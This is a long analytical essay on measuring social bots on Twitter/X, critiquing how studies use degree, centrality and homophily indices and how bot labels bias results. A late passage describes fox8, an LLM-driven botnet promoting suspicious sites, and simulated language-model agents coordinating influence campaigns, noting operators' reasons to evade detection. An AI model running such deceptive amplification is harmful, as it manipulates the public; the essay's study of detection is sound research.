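Schuchard, Crooks and colleagues (2019), in *Bots in Nets*, compared three debates using labels that do not depend on retweet volume. Their tool, DeBot, finds accounts whose activity is suspiciously well matched in time. It identified 14,661 bots among 5.2 million users, or 0.28 per cent, and these posted 6.8 per cent of the tweets. Dividing the totals for each debate gives the average out-strength of both groups:

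| Debate | Bots' share of users | Retweets per bot | Retweets per other account | Retweets as a share of bots' tweets | Retweets as a share of others' tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US primaries, February | 0.20% | 211 | 3.7 | 77% | 56% |
| Ukraine conflict, August | 0.65% | 14 | 1.7 | 63% | 49% |
| Turkish censorship, December | 0.38% | 16 | 2.0 | 66% | 66% |

Bots retweeted more than other accounts in all three debates, about 57 times as much in the American debate and about eight times as much in the Ukrainian and Turkish ones. A threshold tuned on the American data would therefore miss most of the Ukrainian and Turkish bots. In the Turkish debate, retweets made up the same share of posts for both groups, so a lack of original posts would not have helped identify bots.

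Bots and people also overlapped a lot in how often they posted, which the averages don't show. Most accounts of both kinds posted fewer than ten times, and in all three debates the accounts that posted the most were ones DeBot had not labelled as bots. The largest difference was in the share of accounts that tweeted only once, which was 41 to 53 percentage points higher among people than among bots. This is probably partly because DeBot can hardly match the timing of an account that posts once.

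Schuchard and colleagues also ranked accounts by centrality, a family of measures of how well connected an account is. In the American debate, bots made up 43 of the top 100 accounts by eigenvector centrality, which rewards links to well-connected accounts. The researchers interpret this as influence, but they calculated degree centrality from an account's total connections, which combines the retweets it made with those it received. An account can score well on a measure like that by retweeting many people, even if nobody retweets it.

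### Bots that hardly retweet

During the British election of December 2019, bots tweeting about Brexit "very often" limited themselves to one or a few retweets, according to *Brexit and Bots* (Bruno, Lambiotte and Saracco, 2021). The study collected more than 10 million tweets containing the word "Brexit" and classed the 7 per cent of users with the highest Botometer scores as bots. Bots were about 2 per cent of each day's users until 6 December, when Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn debated on television, and 11 per cent on election day, six days later. The new bots tweeted less than those already active, mainly because they retweeted less.

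Bruno and colleagues also found that bots sat at the edge of the retweet graph and kept to a single community. As they acknowledge, low degree may account for some of this. Their measure of how widely an account spreads its links is

P = 1 − Σ (k_c / k)²

where k is the account's number of neighbours and k_c is the number of those in community c. An account with one neighbour always gets P = 0. It "keeps to one community" because it has no second link to put anywhere else.

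The researchers think that somebody injected these bots to make Brexit more prominent before the vote, but many of the quiet bots could have been occasional users whom Botometer mislabelled. The debate had often drawn about 50,000 users a day, and it drew 350,000 on election day, so many of them were presumably people who rarely tweet about politics, or rarely tweet at all. Elmas and colleagues describe a reproducible error in which Botometer labels inactive accounts as bots. Bruno and colleagues saw the same pattern in their data when they tested other thresholds, but the scores still came from Botometer, so the test does not rule out mislabelling.

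Either many bots are not high-volume accounts, or this study mislabelled many quiet people as bots. In both cases, part of the difference between the impeachment bots and the Brexit bots must come from the detection tools. *Insights into elections*, a study of the 2018 US midterm elections, combined the results of several such tools and found minimal overlap between the accounts they had flagged.

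### Repeated reposts on X

Recent work seldom compares the degrees of bots and people directly. *A global comparison of social media bot and human characteristics* (Ng and Carley, 2025) comes closest, reporting that in its sample bots had star-shaped interaction patterns and people had hierarchical ones. Twitter's records also represent most cascades as stars, so a star shape alone is not a reliable sign of a bot.

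Recent evidence on out-strength is better. On X, users can undo a repost and then make it again, which puts the same post back into their followers' timelines. Each repetition raises the reposter's out-strength and the author's in-strength by one but leaves their degrees unchanged. Dan's six retweets of Ana could therefore be of six different posts or of the same post six times.

In *Attentional DoS*, Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026) looked for accounts that reposted the same post repeatedly. Their data covered 4.43 billion reposts from Japanese-language X between April 2025 and March 2026, all in cascades with at least 1,000 reactions. Only 0.2 per cent of account-post pairs involved repeats, but 357,044 accounts had reposted at least one post three or more times. Of these accounts, 8,685 had done so with 100 or more posts, and they were responsible for 88 per cent of the pairs with three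 or more reposts.

When several of these habitual accounts repeatedly retweeted the same post, it was usually commercial spam in Chinese. For 81 per cent of the political posts that were repeatedly retweeted, only one account did the repeating, typically between three and nine times. Toya and colleagues did not label accounts as bots or people, so some of these accounts may be scripts, but a single fervent supporter would produce the same pattern. A researcher can remove the distortion by counting each pair of account and post once.

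### What degree can establish about an account

Elmas and colleagues provide enough data to test a simple rule that classifies an account as a retweet bot if at least 80 per cent of its posts are retweets. The rule catches 86 per cent of the accounts that sold retweets and wrongly flags 9 per cent of the human ones. In a debate with 100,000 accounts, of which 1 per cent are bots of this type, it would flag 860 of the 1,000 bots and 8,910 of the 99,000 people, so only about one flagged account in eleven would be a bot.

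The 9 per cent may be too high, because many of the retweet-heavy "humans" came from collections about elections and the stock market, where some labels could be wrong. Even at 3 per cent, there would still be more than three people for every bot. Elmas and colleagues warn that such a rule would probably misclassify thousands of real users.

Very high counts are more informative. An account that consistently makes 5,000 retweets a day would have to retweet about every 12 seconds for 16 hours a day, so we can reasonably infer that software is involved. But the count doesn't show whether anyone paid for the retweets or whether other accounts are part of the same scheme. Few amplifiers need to retweet that often. If a buyer hires 1,000 accounts to retweet a candidate once each, every account has an out-degree of 1, the same as almost half the accounts in the Italian debate.

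## Measuring whether bots retweet people or other bots

Even when hired accounts have the same degrees as ordinary supporters, the accounts they retweet might reveal them, so researchers have also looked at what kind of account is at each end of an edge.

Homophily is a tendency to interact with one's own kind more than a stated baseline predicts, and heterophily is the same tendency towards the other kind. In a town where 95 per cent of people speak French, someone whose friends are 95 per cent French-speaking shows no preference, whether they speak French or English themselves.

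Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman (2018), in *Detecting Influence Campaigns in Social Networks Using the Ising Model*, concluded from six political events that bots are heterophilous and people are homophilous, and built a bot detector on that finding. Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues drew the same conclusion in an expanded version. But their data suggest that bots and people both mostly retweet people, and neither version compares the figures with a baseline.

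### Six events and 1,707 hand-labelled accounts

The 2018 version describes the data as follows:

| Event | Period | Tweets | Users | Accounts labelled by hand | Bots among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizzagate | Nov–Dec 2016 | 1,025,911 | 176,822 | 304 | 23 |
| Black Lives Matter 2015 | Jan–Dec 2015 | 477,344 | 242,164 | 262 | 21 |
| US presidential debate | Sep–Oct 2016 | 2,435,886 | 995,918 | 300 | 30 |
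| Macron Leaks | May 2017 | 570,295 | 150,848 | 256 | 19 |
| Hungarian election | Apr 2018 | 504,170 | 198,433 | 300 | 24 |
| Black Lives Matter 2016 | Sep 2016 | 1,274,596 | 545,937 | 285 | 30 |

Macron Leaks was the release of Emmanuel Macron's emails during the French presidential election. For the American data, the earlier version describes the first debate and almost a million users, while the later version describes the second debate and 78,000 users, though both give about the same number of tweets. It is therefore unclear which accounts the American results describe.

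The labellers marked each account as "human", "bot" or "no idea". They considered how much of its activity was retweeting, how varied and creative its posts were, and whether its name, picture and follower numbers looked like a person's. They relied mainly on what the account was doing in 2018, even for the events of 2015 and 2016.

According to the expanded version, the team chose half of these accounts from the 300 retweeted by the most users, and half from the 300 that had retweeted the most users. A purely random sample might have contained no bots.

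The researchers then graphed the retweets among the hand-labelled Pizzagate accounts, and saw that both bots and people retweeted people much more than they retweeted bots. But each of the 23 bots had only 22 other bots to retweet, compared with 281 other accounts. Half the sample also consisted of popular authors, who were presumably mostly people. The graph would have looked much the same if whether an account was automated had no effect on whether bots retweeted it.

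### Retweets per target

For a larger comparison, the team used BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, and counted every account that scored above 0.5 as a bot. This labeled all but a few hundred users per event. They considered these labels less reliable than the hand-made ones, but good enough to show the general pattern.

They then calculated two ratios for each account:

- retweets per human target: the number of times it retweeted people, divided by the number of different people it retweeted;
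- retweets per bot target: the number of times it retweeted bots, divided by the number of different bots it retweeted.

Suppose that in the five-account graph, Ana and Ben are people and Cara is a bot. Dan retweeted two people eight times in total, so his ratio for human targets is 4. He retweeted one bot once, so his ratio for bot targets is 1.

The 2018 version gives these averages:

| Event | Bots retweeting people | Bots retweeting bots | People retweeting people | People retweeting bots |
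|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizzagate | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Black Lives Matter 2015 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| US presidential debate | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Macron Leaks | 1.26 | 0.08 | 1.13 | 0.05 |
| Hungarian election | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Black Lives Matter 2016 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The researchers compared the distributions behind these averages with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, which measure the largest gap between two distributions and give a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. They made four comparisons per event, and 23 of the 24 p-values were below one in a million. The exception was 0.013, for the comparison between bots retweeting people and people retweeting people in the 2015 Black Lives Matter data.

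The researchers interpret the higher averages for human targets as heterophily among bots and homophily among people. Their detector assumes that the most likely retweet is a bot retweeting a person, followed by a person retweeting a person, a bot retweeting a bot and, least likely, a person retweeting a bot. They suppose that programmers make bots retweet people without much regard to content, and that people recognise bots and avoid retweeting them. They say they did no rigorous analysis to support these assumptions. The averages follow the assumed order in four of the six events. In the other two, the Hungarian election and Black Lives Matter 2016, people had a slightly higher average than bots for human targets.

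With more than 100,000 accounts per event, a test can detect a trivial difference, so the tiny p-values do not show that the differences are large. In the Pizzagate data, the difference between 0.99 and 0.98 and the difference between 0.99 and 0.18 were both statistically significant.

### What the averages record

An account becomes a target only when somebody retweets it at least once, so the ratio for any account that has a target is at least 1. Yet 22 of the 24 averages are below 1. Under the published definition, this is possible only if the researchers entered a zero for every account that had no target of that kind. Each average is then a product:

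average = (share of accounts with at least one such target) × (mean ratio among those accounts)

The second factor is at least 1, so the share cannot exceed the average. At most 18 per cent of the Pizzagate bots and at most 12 per cent of the people retweeted any bot. The averages for bot targets therefore mostly reflect whether an account retweeted any bot, and give little information about how its retweets were divided between bots and people.

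The ratios can be very misleading in extreme cases. If an account retweets 500 different bots once each and one person twice, it scores 1 for bot targets and 2 for human targets. By this measure it is heterophilous, although more than 99 per cent of its retweets went to bots.

An account that ignores the difference between bots and people can also produce the reported pattern. If a share p of all retweets goes to bots, and an account makes n retweets without regard to who is automated, the chance that it retweets at least one bot is

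1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Neither version reports the share of retweets that go to bots, but suppose it is 2 per cent. An account that makes six retweets then has an 11 per cent chance of retweeting at least one bot, and is almost certain to retweet at least one person. If it never retweets anyone twice, its expected scores are about 1.00 for people and 0.11 for bots. The people in the Pizzagate data averaged 0.98 and 0.12.

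The gap between human and bot targets can therefore be explained without any preference. Bots and people also favoured human targets to almost the same degree. Their averages differed by 0.05 or less in five events and by 0.13 in the Macron Leaks data, and people scored higher in two events. Describing this as heterophily in bots and homophily in people is misleading because it suggests that the two groups behave in opposite ways.

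The averages for bot targets differ more clearly, and in the other direction. Bots scored higher than people in all six events, from 1.2 times as high in Hungary to 3.4 times as high in the 2015 Black Lives Matter data. Bots seem to have been more likely than people in the same debate to retweet a bot at least once, which, if anything, suggests homophily among bots.

### Whether activity explains the difference

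Bots may have retweeted more bots only because they retweeted more accounts of every kind. Under the 2 per cent assumption, an account that makes ten retweets has an 18 per cent chance of retweeting at least one bot, compared with 11 per cent for an account that makes six. That difference is close to the one in the Pizzagate data.

The same formula gives the extra activity needed in each event, whatever the value of p. If every account in a group made the same number of retweets, and the averages roughly equal the shares of accounts that retweeted a bot, bots would have to have made this many times as many retweets as people:

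| Event | Activity ratio needed |
|---|---|
| Hungarian election | 1.2 |
| Pizzagate | 1.6 |
| Black Lives Matter 2016 | 1.6 |
| Macron Leaks | 1.6 |
| US presidential debate | 2.5 |
| Black Lives Matter 2015 | 3.6 |

These ratios are plausible. In the three debates Schuchard and colleagues studied, bots made at least eight times as many retweets as other accounts. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019) reports smaller differences. Conservative bots posted 7.4 tweets each and conservative people 3.9, while liberal bots posted 3.5 and liberal people 2.5. But bots are not always more active. In *BOTTER* (2021), which covers about a million accounts, likely bots and partly automated accounts retweeted the fewest different users, between two and three each.

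The expanded version compares posting rates only for bots that the team's own detector flagged, mostly in other events. These bots posted much more than other accounts about the American debate and Brexit, but not about the French yellow-vest protests. Because the detector flags frequent retweeters, this is weak evidence about the BotOrNot bots used in the averages.

The activity explanation fits the Hungarian and 2016 Black Lives Matter data less well, because bots in those events were slightly less likely than people to retweet at least one human account. If all the bots had retweeted more than people did, they should have been more likely to retweet at least one account of each type. Activity could still be the cause if some bots posted but never retweeted and the rest retweeted heavily. Settling this would require the number of retweets per bot and per person in each event, which neither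 version reports.

### Three ways to measure mixing

A better analysis starts from four totals: how often bots retweeted bots, bots retweeted people, people retweeted bots and people retweeted people. Researchers summarise these totals in several ways, and the choice of summary can reverse the conclusion.

The simplest summary is the E-I index, which Krackhardt and Stern proposed in 1988. E is the number of external edges, which link a group to outsiders, and I is the number of internal ones:

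E-I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

The EI index runs from −1, when every edge is internal, to 1, when every edge is external. A researcher can calculate it for a whole network, one group or one person, as *Krackhardt’s EI-index* explains. For bots in a retweet graph, the external edges are their retweets of people and the internal edges are their retweets of other bots.

The assortativity coefficient of Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, compares the internal edges with the number expected by chance:

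r = (Σ eᵢᵢ − Σ aᵢbᵢ) / (1 − Σ aᵢbᵢ)

Here eᵢᵢ is the share of all retweets that stay within group i, aᵢ is the share that group i makes, and bᵢ is the share that it receives. If accounts retweet without regard to group, the expected share within a group is aᵢ × bᵢ, and r is 0. If every retweet stays within its group, r is 1. Newman's example of strong homophily is mixing by race among heterosexual partners in San Francisco, where r is 0.62.

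*Interior--Boundary Assortativity Profiles on Networks and Applications to SIS Epidemic Dynamics* (2026) shows that the coefficient is a rescaled form of directed modularity. Louvain and similar algorithms divide a graph into communities by searching for the division with the highest modularity.

The third approach compares observed and expected retweets separately for each pair of groups:

expected retweets from i to j = (retweets made by i × retweets received by j) / all retweets

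Group i retweets group j more than expected by chance if the ratio of observed to expected retweets is above 1, and less if it is below 1.

### An example in which nobody has a preference

In this invented example, bots retweet 2,000 times, and 40 of those retweets are of other bots. People retweet 8,000 times, and 160 of those retweets are of bots.

| | Retweets of bots | Retweets of people | Total made |
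|---|---|---|---|
| By bots | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| By people | 160 | 7,840 | 8,000 |
| Total received | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The E-I index for bots is (1,960 − 40) / 2,000 = 0.96, which suggests extreme heterophily. For people it is (160 − 7,840) / 8,000 = −0.96, which suggests equally extreme homophily.

The observed share of retweets within groups is (40 + 7,840) / 10,000 = 0.788. The expected share is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.98, which is also 0.788, so the assortativity coefficient r is 0. The expected number of retweets of bots by bots is 2,000 × 200 / 10,000 = 40, the same as the observed number, so the ratio of observed to expected is 1. The other three ratios are also 1.

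Bots and people both direct 2 per cent of their retweets to bots, so the two groups make the same choices here. The E-I index shows heterophily for bots and homophily for people only because bots receive few retweets from anyone. The "retweets per target" averages can also be mistaken for evidence that the two groups choose differently.

A score of 0 also means different things on the two indices. On the E-I index it means that there are equal numbers of internal and external edges, while an assortativity of 0 means that there are as many internal edges as chance predicts. In the example, assortativity is 0 although internal retweets outnumber external ones by almost four to one. *Are we always in strife?* (2022), a study of echo chambers among Australian Twitter users, describes 0 on either index as a balance between internal and external edges, which is correct only for the E-I index. *Promoting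 and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019-2020 bushfires* (2022) modified the E-I index to account for edge weights and unequal group sizes.

Current bot detectors still use measures without a baseline. In *HW-GNN*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) calculate homophily as the share of edges that join two accounts with the same label, which would be 0.788 in the example. They use this number to tune a detector, and it may work well for that, but it is not evidence of a preference. In *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) assume that sophisticated bots deliberately interact with real users to avoid detection. Some bots may well do this, but the bots in the example direct 98 per cent of their retweets to people without any such strategy.

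### Why bots may receive few retweets

If bots rarely retweet each other, part of the reason can be that they write few posts to retweet. Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman describe the bots they are looking for as accounts that amplify people instead of writing posts. In a group made up entirely of such bots, no bot has posts for the others to retweet, so the retweet graph cannot contain bot-to-bot edges, however closely the bots cooperate.

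Twitter's records omit the path a retweet took, which can also hide cooperation between bots. If one bot is programmed to copy another bot's retweets of people, the copying adds no edge between the two bots to the graph. A botnet built to relay retweets this way would therefore look perfectly heterophilous.

### Choosing a baseline

The original conclusion is easier to defend if the baseline is each group's share of accounts. Suppose that bots make up 10 per cent of the accounts in the invented debate. They receive only 2 per cent of the retweets, so both groups retweet bots much less than the bots' share of accounts would suggest. By this measure, bots are heterophilous and people are homophilous.

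A baseline that uses the number of accounts in each group mixes popularity with preference. Newman's baseline holds fixed the number of retweets each group receives, so researchers can use it to test whether bots and people distribute their own retweets differently. This makes it more useful for telling the two apart by whom they retweet. The number of accounts is a better baseline for studying whether people avoid bots, although a researcher would also have to allow for bots that write little.

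Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures*, show how much the raw share of same-label edges depends on group sizes. They consider 100 nodes and link every pair with the same probability. If the two groups are equal in size, half of the edges are expected to join nodes with the same label. If the groups have 98 and 2 members, the expected share is 96 per cent. Assortativity is 0 in both cases. *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (2022) recommends the undirected version of assortativity, which it calls "adjusted homophily", and notes that machine-learning researchers rarely use it.

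### Small groups and opposite tendencies

Assortativity has its own weakness when bots are rare. The table below keeps people's 8,000 retweets as they were and changes only how many of the bots' 2,000 retweets go to bots:

| Bots' retweets of bots | E-I index for bots | Observed / expected, bot to bot | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.92 | 0.04 |

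In the top row, no bot retweets another bot, while in the bottom row bots retweet one another almost twice as often as expected. Assortativity differs by only 0.07 between the rows because most retweets are between people. A researcher could easily dismiss values of −0.03 and 0.04 as "no pattern", but the observed-to-expected ratio shows a clear pattern.

Karimi and Oliveira (2022), in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, show the same problem with simulated networks. When they kept the strength of homophily fixed and shrank the minority, assortativity fell from 0.6 towards 0. On GitHub, a site where programmers collaborate, women make up 6 per cent of the network. Assortativity by gender there is 0.04, but about 0.15 after they adjust for group size.

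Assortativity can be 0 when one group is homophilic and the other equally heterophilic. Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman describe people as homophilic and bots as heterophilic, so a score of 0 would not by itself refute them. It could mean either that the two groups have opposite preferences or that both favor the same popular accounts. The four totals and the number of accounts in each group give much more information than any single index.

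There may be no perfect index of whether bots retweet people or other bots. Mironov and Prokhorenkova list properties that a homophily measure should have. For example, adding an edge within a group should raise the measure, and it should have the same value for all networks whose edges don't depend on labels. They construct a measure with all these properties for undirected graphs, but prove that none exists for directed graphs, such as retweet graphs.

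Even a clear ratio needs checking against individual accounts, because a single bot that retweeted one other bot 60 extra times could produce the bottom row of the table. Counting each pair of accounts once would reveal this, but Newman's error estimate for r would not because it treats every edge as an independent observation.

### When bots are the majority

Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, studied retweets and quotes among the most connected accounts in the Black Lives Matter debate of 7–8 June 2020. They labelled most of these accounts (50,982) as bots and 27,221 as people, and left about 14,000 unclassified. About 42 per cent of the interactions were between two bots and 12 per cent between two people, which leaves 46 per cent between a bot and a person.

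Li and colleagues do not compare these shares with chance, but their figures allow a rough check. Bots were 65 per cent of the labelled accounts. If accounts were paired at random, 42.5 per cent of pairs would be two bots, 12.1 per cent two people and 45.4 per cent mixed, almost exactly what they observed. Undirected assortativity is about −0.01, which cannot be distinguished from 0 because the published percentages are rounded.

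The E-I index is 0.05 for these bots and 0.59 for the people, so here the people would count as heterophilous. This is again because people in this network had more bots than people available to retweet.

The check has a weakness because Li and colleagues also recorded original posts as links from an account to itself. If the published percentages include these links, the true shares within each group are lower, and the network would be somewhat heterophilous.

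By 1–2 September, interactions about Black Lives Matter among the same accounts had fallen by more than nine-tenths. The share between two bots had risen to 68 per cent, and the share between two people had dropped to 6 per cent. This gives an assortativity of about 0.15, or mild homophily. Bots were more likely than people to still be retweeting about the movement, but that alone would not raise assortativity, because the baseline accounts for each group's share of the activity. The accounts that remained active seem to have interacted more within their own group, though it is impossible to tell from the percentages whether bots, people or both had changed.

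## Why other studies find different mixing, and what bot labels contribute

Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman concluded that bots prefer to retweet people. In studies of three other votes, bots seemed to seek out prominent people in Catalonia, seemed to prefer one another in Italy, and divided their retweets evenly between bots and people in the United States. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers did not compare their bots with the same baseline. They also used different detectors, which counted very different accounts as bots, including news organisations and party leaders.

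### Catalonia, 2017: bots around prominent people

*Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico, 2018) draws on 3.6 million tweets by 523,000 users (almost a million, according to the abstract) around the Catalan independence referendum of 1 October 2017. The bot detector labelled nearly a third of the users as bots. Bots produced 23.6 per cent of the posts, and their interactions with people made up 19 per cent of all retweets, mentions and replies. About three-quarters of those interactions were retweets.

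To study the network's structure, the team kept a link from one user to another only if the first had retweeted the second at least once and also replied to or mentioned them. This left a core of about 12,000 users and 16,000 links. The rule removes chance retweets without an arbitrary threshold, but it also removes accounts that only retweet, which are the plainest amplifiers.

People in the core were on average 1.8 times as central as bots by PageRank, a measure that rewards links from accounts that are themselves central. The researchers ranked people by the interactions they received from bots, and again by those they received from other people. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.62 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). The correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the links while preserving the degree distribution. They concluded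 that bots strategically target influential people.

Bots and people may have favoured the same popular accounts. People's interactions with well-connected bots gave an even higher correlation, 0.75, but that wouldn't suggest people were strategically targeting bots. The team also read 2,413 tweets and found that bots mainly promoted news headlines from the best-connected accounts, as a script that retweets popular posts would.

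The shuffling test seems to count against this simpler explanation, but it is hard to interpret. A popular account that stays popular in the shuffled network should still receive links from both groups, so some correlation should remain. But with 16,000 links among 12,000 users, most accounts probably received at most one link. An account with a single link receives it from a bot or a person but not both, which lowers the correlation.

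### Italy, 2018: people who retweet "bots"

In *Influence of augmented humans in online interactions during voting events*, Stella, Cristoforetti and De Domenico (2018) found almost the reverse in the Italian general election of March 2018. They collected 966,483 tweets by 194,273 users, and a neural network labelled 13.4 per cent of the users as bots. People retweeting bots accounted for 43 per cent of all retweets, and bots retweeting people for only about 4 per cent. Bots were almost twice as central as people. They also found that bots interacted with other bots more than expected by chance.

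Nine of the ten best-connected accounts were labelled bots, but these were mainly news organisations and politicians' public profiles. Much of the 43 per cent therefore probably consists of Italians sharing news reports and statements by party leaders. The team repeated the analysis without the two communities formed around news media, and the proportions changed by only about 0.02. But this test still included the politicians, because they belonged to the party communities.

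One account in the Italian data, which the researchers call User01 and label human, does look like the centre of an amplification scheme. In a core network built by the same rule as the Catalan one, it had links with 2,700 bots and 55 people, and its community was 97.9 per cent bots. It had fewer than 100 followers, yet one of its posts set off the largest cascade in the study. The links in this network have no direction, so they do not show how much of the amplification came from the bots.

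The team classed 1,010 people as "augmented humans", meaning that at least half of their neighbours in the core were bots. Most of them are much weaker cases than User01. In the seven other large communities, bots made up about 19 per cent of accounts on average. Four neighbours drawn at random from such a community would include at least two bots 17 per cent of the time. The augmented humans were 12.7 per cent of the people in the core, so chance could account for many of them.

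### The United States, 2018: an even split and an inner core

Luceri, Cardoso and Giordano (2020), in *Down the bot hole*, followed 943,126 accounts through the year before the US midterm elections of November 2018. They labelled 184,545 of them, almost 20 per cent, as bots with Botometer. These bots posted 43 per cent of the 98 million tweets. Half of the bots' retweets were of posts by bots, compared with about a third of people's retweets.

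Luceri and colleagues used a published list of tweet IDs to download the tweets in December 2019, when 26 per cent were no longer available. Their data are therefore likely to be missing accounts that Twitter had already suspended, which may have included the most obvious bots.

The team also used k-cores to measure how deeply each account was embedded in the retweet graph. A k-core is what remains after repeatedly removing accounts with fewer than k links, until every remaining account has at least k links to the others. An account's core number is the highest k for which it belongs to the k-core.

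In the five-account graph, Eve has one link, so she drops out at k = 2. Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan are all linked to one another, so each keeps three links and they form the 3-core. Dan is as deeply embedded as Ana, although four accounts retweeted her and nobody retweeted him.

Luceri and colleagues found that hyperactive bots made up a growing share of the k-core as k increased. They define an account as hyperactive if it was active over more than one day and averaged more than one tweet a day. They describe the inner core as the most central and influential part of the network. But they define a k-core by each account's degree, without separating the retweets it made from those it received, so a bot can reach the inner core by retweeting many well-connected accounts. Among less active accounts, people were more central than bots, which also suggests that core position depends heavily on activity.

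The choice of centrality measure may explain why bots were peripheral in Catalonia and central in the United States. PageRank depends on the links an account receives, and an account that only retweets receives none. A k-core analysis can place the same account near the center because of the links it makes.

### The three votes against one baseline

The observed-to-expected ratio and the assortativity coefficient allow the three votes to be compared on the same baseline. Both require the share of interactions in each direction between and within the two groups, people and bots. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) gives all four shares for Catalonia: 76 per cent of interactions ran from people to people, 19 per cent from bots to people, 3 per cent from people to bots and 2 per cent from bots to bots.

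For Italy, the shares follow from three published figures. Bots made about 6 per cent of all interactions and directed about 4 per cent of the total at people, which leaves 2 per cent between bots. People's interactions with bots were 46 per cent. In the United States, bots made 45 per cent of the retweets and received 41 per cent. The results are:

| | Catalonia | Italy | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
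| Bots' share of accounts | nearly 33% | 13% | 20% |
| Share of bots' interactions that went to bots | 10% | 33% | 50% |
| Share of people's interactions that went to bots | 4% | 49% | 34% |
| Observed / expected, bot to bot | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Assortativity | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.17 |

The Catalan and Italian figures include mentions and replies, while the American ones cover only retweets. The first two columns also use rounded percentages, but rounding alone would not change whether either ratio is above or below 1.

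The first two conclusions are reversed. The Catalan bots, which were said to target people, interacted with one another almost twice as often as expected, while the Italian bots, which were said to prefer one another, did so less often than expected. The Italian researchers may have used a baseline closer to the number of accounts in each group. Bots were 13 per cent of the accounts but received a third of the interactions sent by bots, which looks like homophily by that baseline, yet they also received half of the interactions sent by people.

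Even the values above 1 may not reflect a preference for bots. Suppose two equally active language communities never retweet each other. Bots make up 23 per cent of accounts in one and 60 per cent in the other, and within each community accounts retweet without regard to who is a bot. If a researcher analyses the two communities together, bots retweet bots 1.2 times as often as expected and assortativity is 0.14, close to the American values.

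The two percentages come from *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13* (2020), in which Beskow and Carley ran their own detector, Bot-Hunter, on 27 million accounts that tweeted about Covid-19 in March and April 2020. Bot-Hunter labelled 23 per cent of accounts as bots in the British community and 60 per cent in an Asian one whose most influential accounts were Philippine news outlets. Political parties could have the same effect as languages, since partisans mostly retweet their own side. A researcher can check for this by calculating the ratio separately within each community.

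### How the kind of bot changes the mixing

The three votes could also differ because different kinds of bots took part. If most of a debate's bots only retweet, they will add many edges towards people and receive almost none. The Catalan figures fit this fairly well, since bots made 21 per cent of the interactions and received 5 per cent.

An account that broadcasts has the opposite effect. A newspaper that posts its headlines through a scheduling program retweets few people and receives many retweets, so most edges between people and accounts labelled as bots point towards the labelled accounts, which fits the result from Italy. In Beskow and Carley's data, Fox News, MSNBC and CBS News all scored above 0.5 on Bot-Hunter's scale, their threshold for counting an account as a bot.

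Broadcasters also make the totals sensitive to how individual accounts are labelled. If one account receives a tenth of all retweets, changing its label from "human" to "bot" moves a tenth of the graph's total weight from one column of the mixing table to the other, even if no account's behaviour changes.

Bots that write posts and share one another's can produce real homophily. This could have happened in the American data, where bots posted 5.7 million original tweets. Among bots that joined the debate by mid-February 2018, 13 per cent of tweets were original and 83 per cent were retweets. Among those that first appeared around election day, the shares were 25 and 70 per cent. A debate's mixing can therefore change within a year even if the researcher uses the same detector throughout.

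Language models have made it cheaper to run bots that write. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes fox8, a group of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. Yang and Menczer found the group because some accounts had posted messages that referred to their writer as an AI language model. The accounts promoted suspicious websites, and they replied to and retweeted one another. Software for recognising machine-written text could not tell them from people, but their coordination distinguished them. Because the search depended on an operator's carelessness, fox8 may not be typical of botnets that use language models.

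An operator may not need to program such bots to share one another's posts. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) describes simulations in which language-model agents ran an influence campaign among ordinary simulated users. Some teams had only a common goal, some also knew who their teammates were, and some discussed and voted on a strategy. The more organised teams formed denser networks and interacted more reciprocally. Teams whose agents only knew the goal and their teammates coordinated almost as much as teams that discussed and voted.

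Simulated agents are only weak evidence about what operators do on a real platform. The Chinese farm that X reported in August 2026 included accounts that amplified posts by real Americans, so recent botnets can still direct their retweets at people. Bots that can write do not have to retweet each other, and an operator who knows how researchers search for botnets has a reason to stop them from doing so.

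### When the label contains the pattern

All these results depend on someone's decision about which accounts are bots. In the six-event study, Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues told their labellers to compare each account's retweets with its original posts, because bots "generally retweet others more than they tweet original content". The labellers could also use other clues and their own judgement.

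If labellers treat heavy retweeting as a sign that an account is a bot, researchers cannot use those labels to show that bots retweet a lot. The labels can also affect measures of mixing, because accounts chosen for writing little give each other little to retweet. Labellers who choose such accounts will find few retweets between bots, even if automation itself has no effect on whom an account retweets.

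Beskow and Carley used the same clue to judge an account that Twitter had suspended, and considered its long run of retweets highly indicative of a bot. The account could also have belonged to a person who rarely writes their own tweets, like many of the supersharers of fake news whom Baribi-Bartov and colleagues studied.

Labellers' politics can distort mixing in the other direction. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) cite evidence in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* that people are more likely to think an account is a bot when they disagree with its opinions. If conservative labellers wrongly mark many liberals as bots, the supposed bots will appear to prefer one another, because liberals mostly retweet other liberals.

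Automatic detectors inherit such problems from the labelled accounts used to train them. Hays and colleagues examined the main public collections of these accounts and found that very simple rules could reproduce many of the labels:

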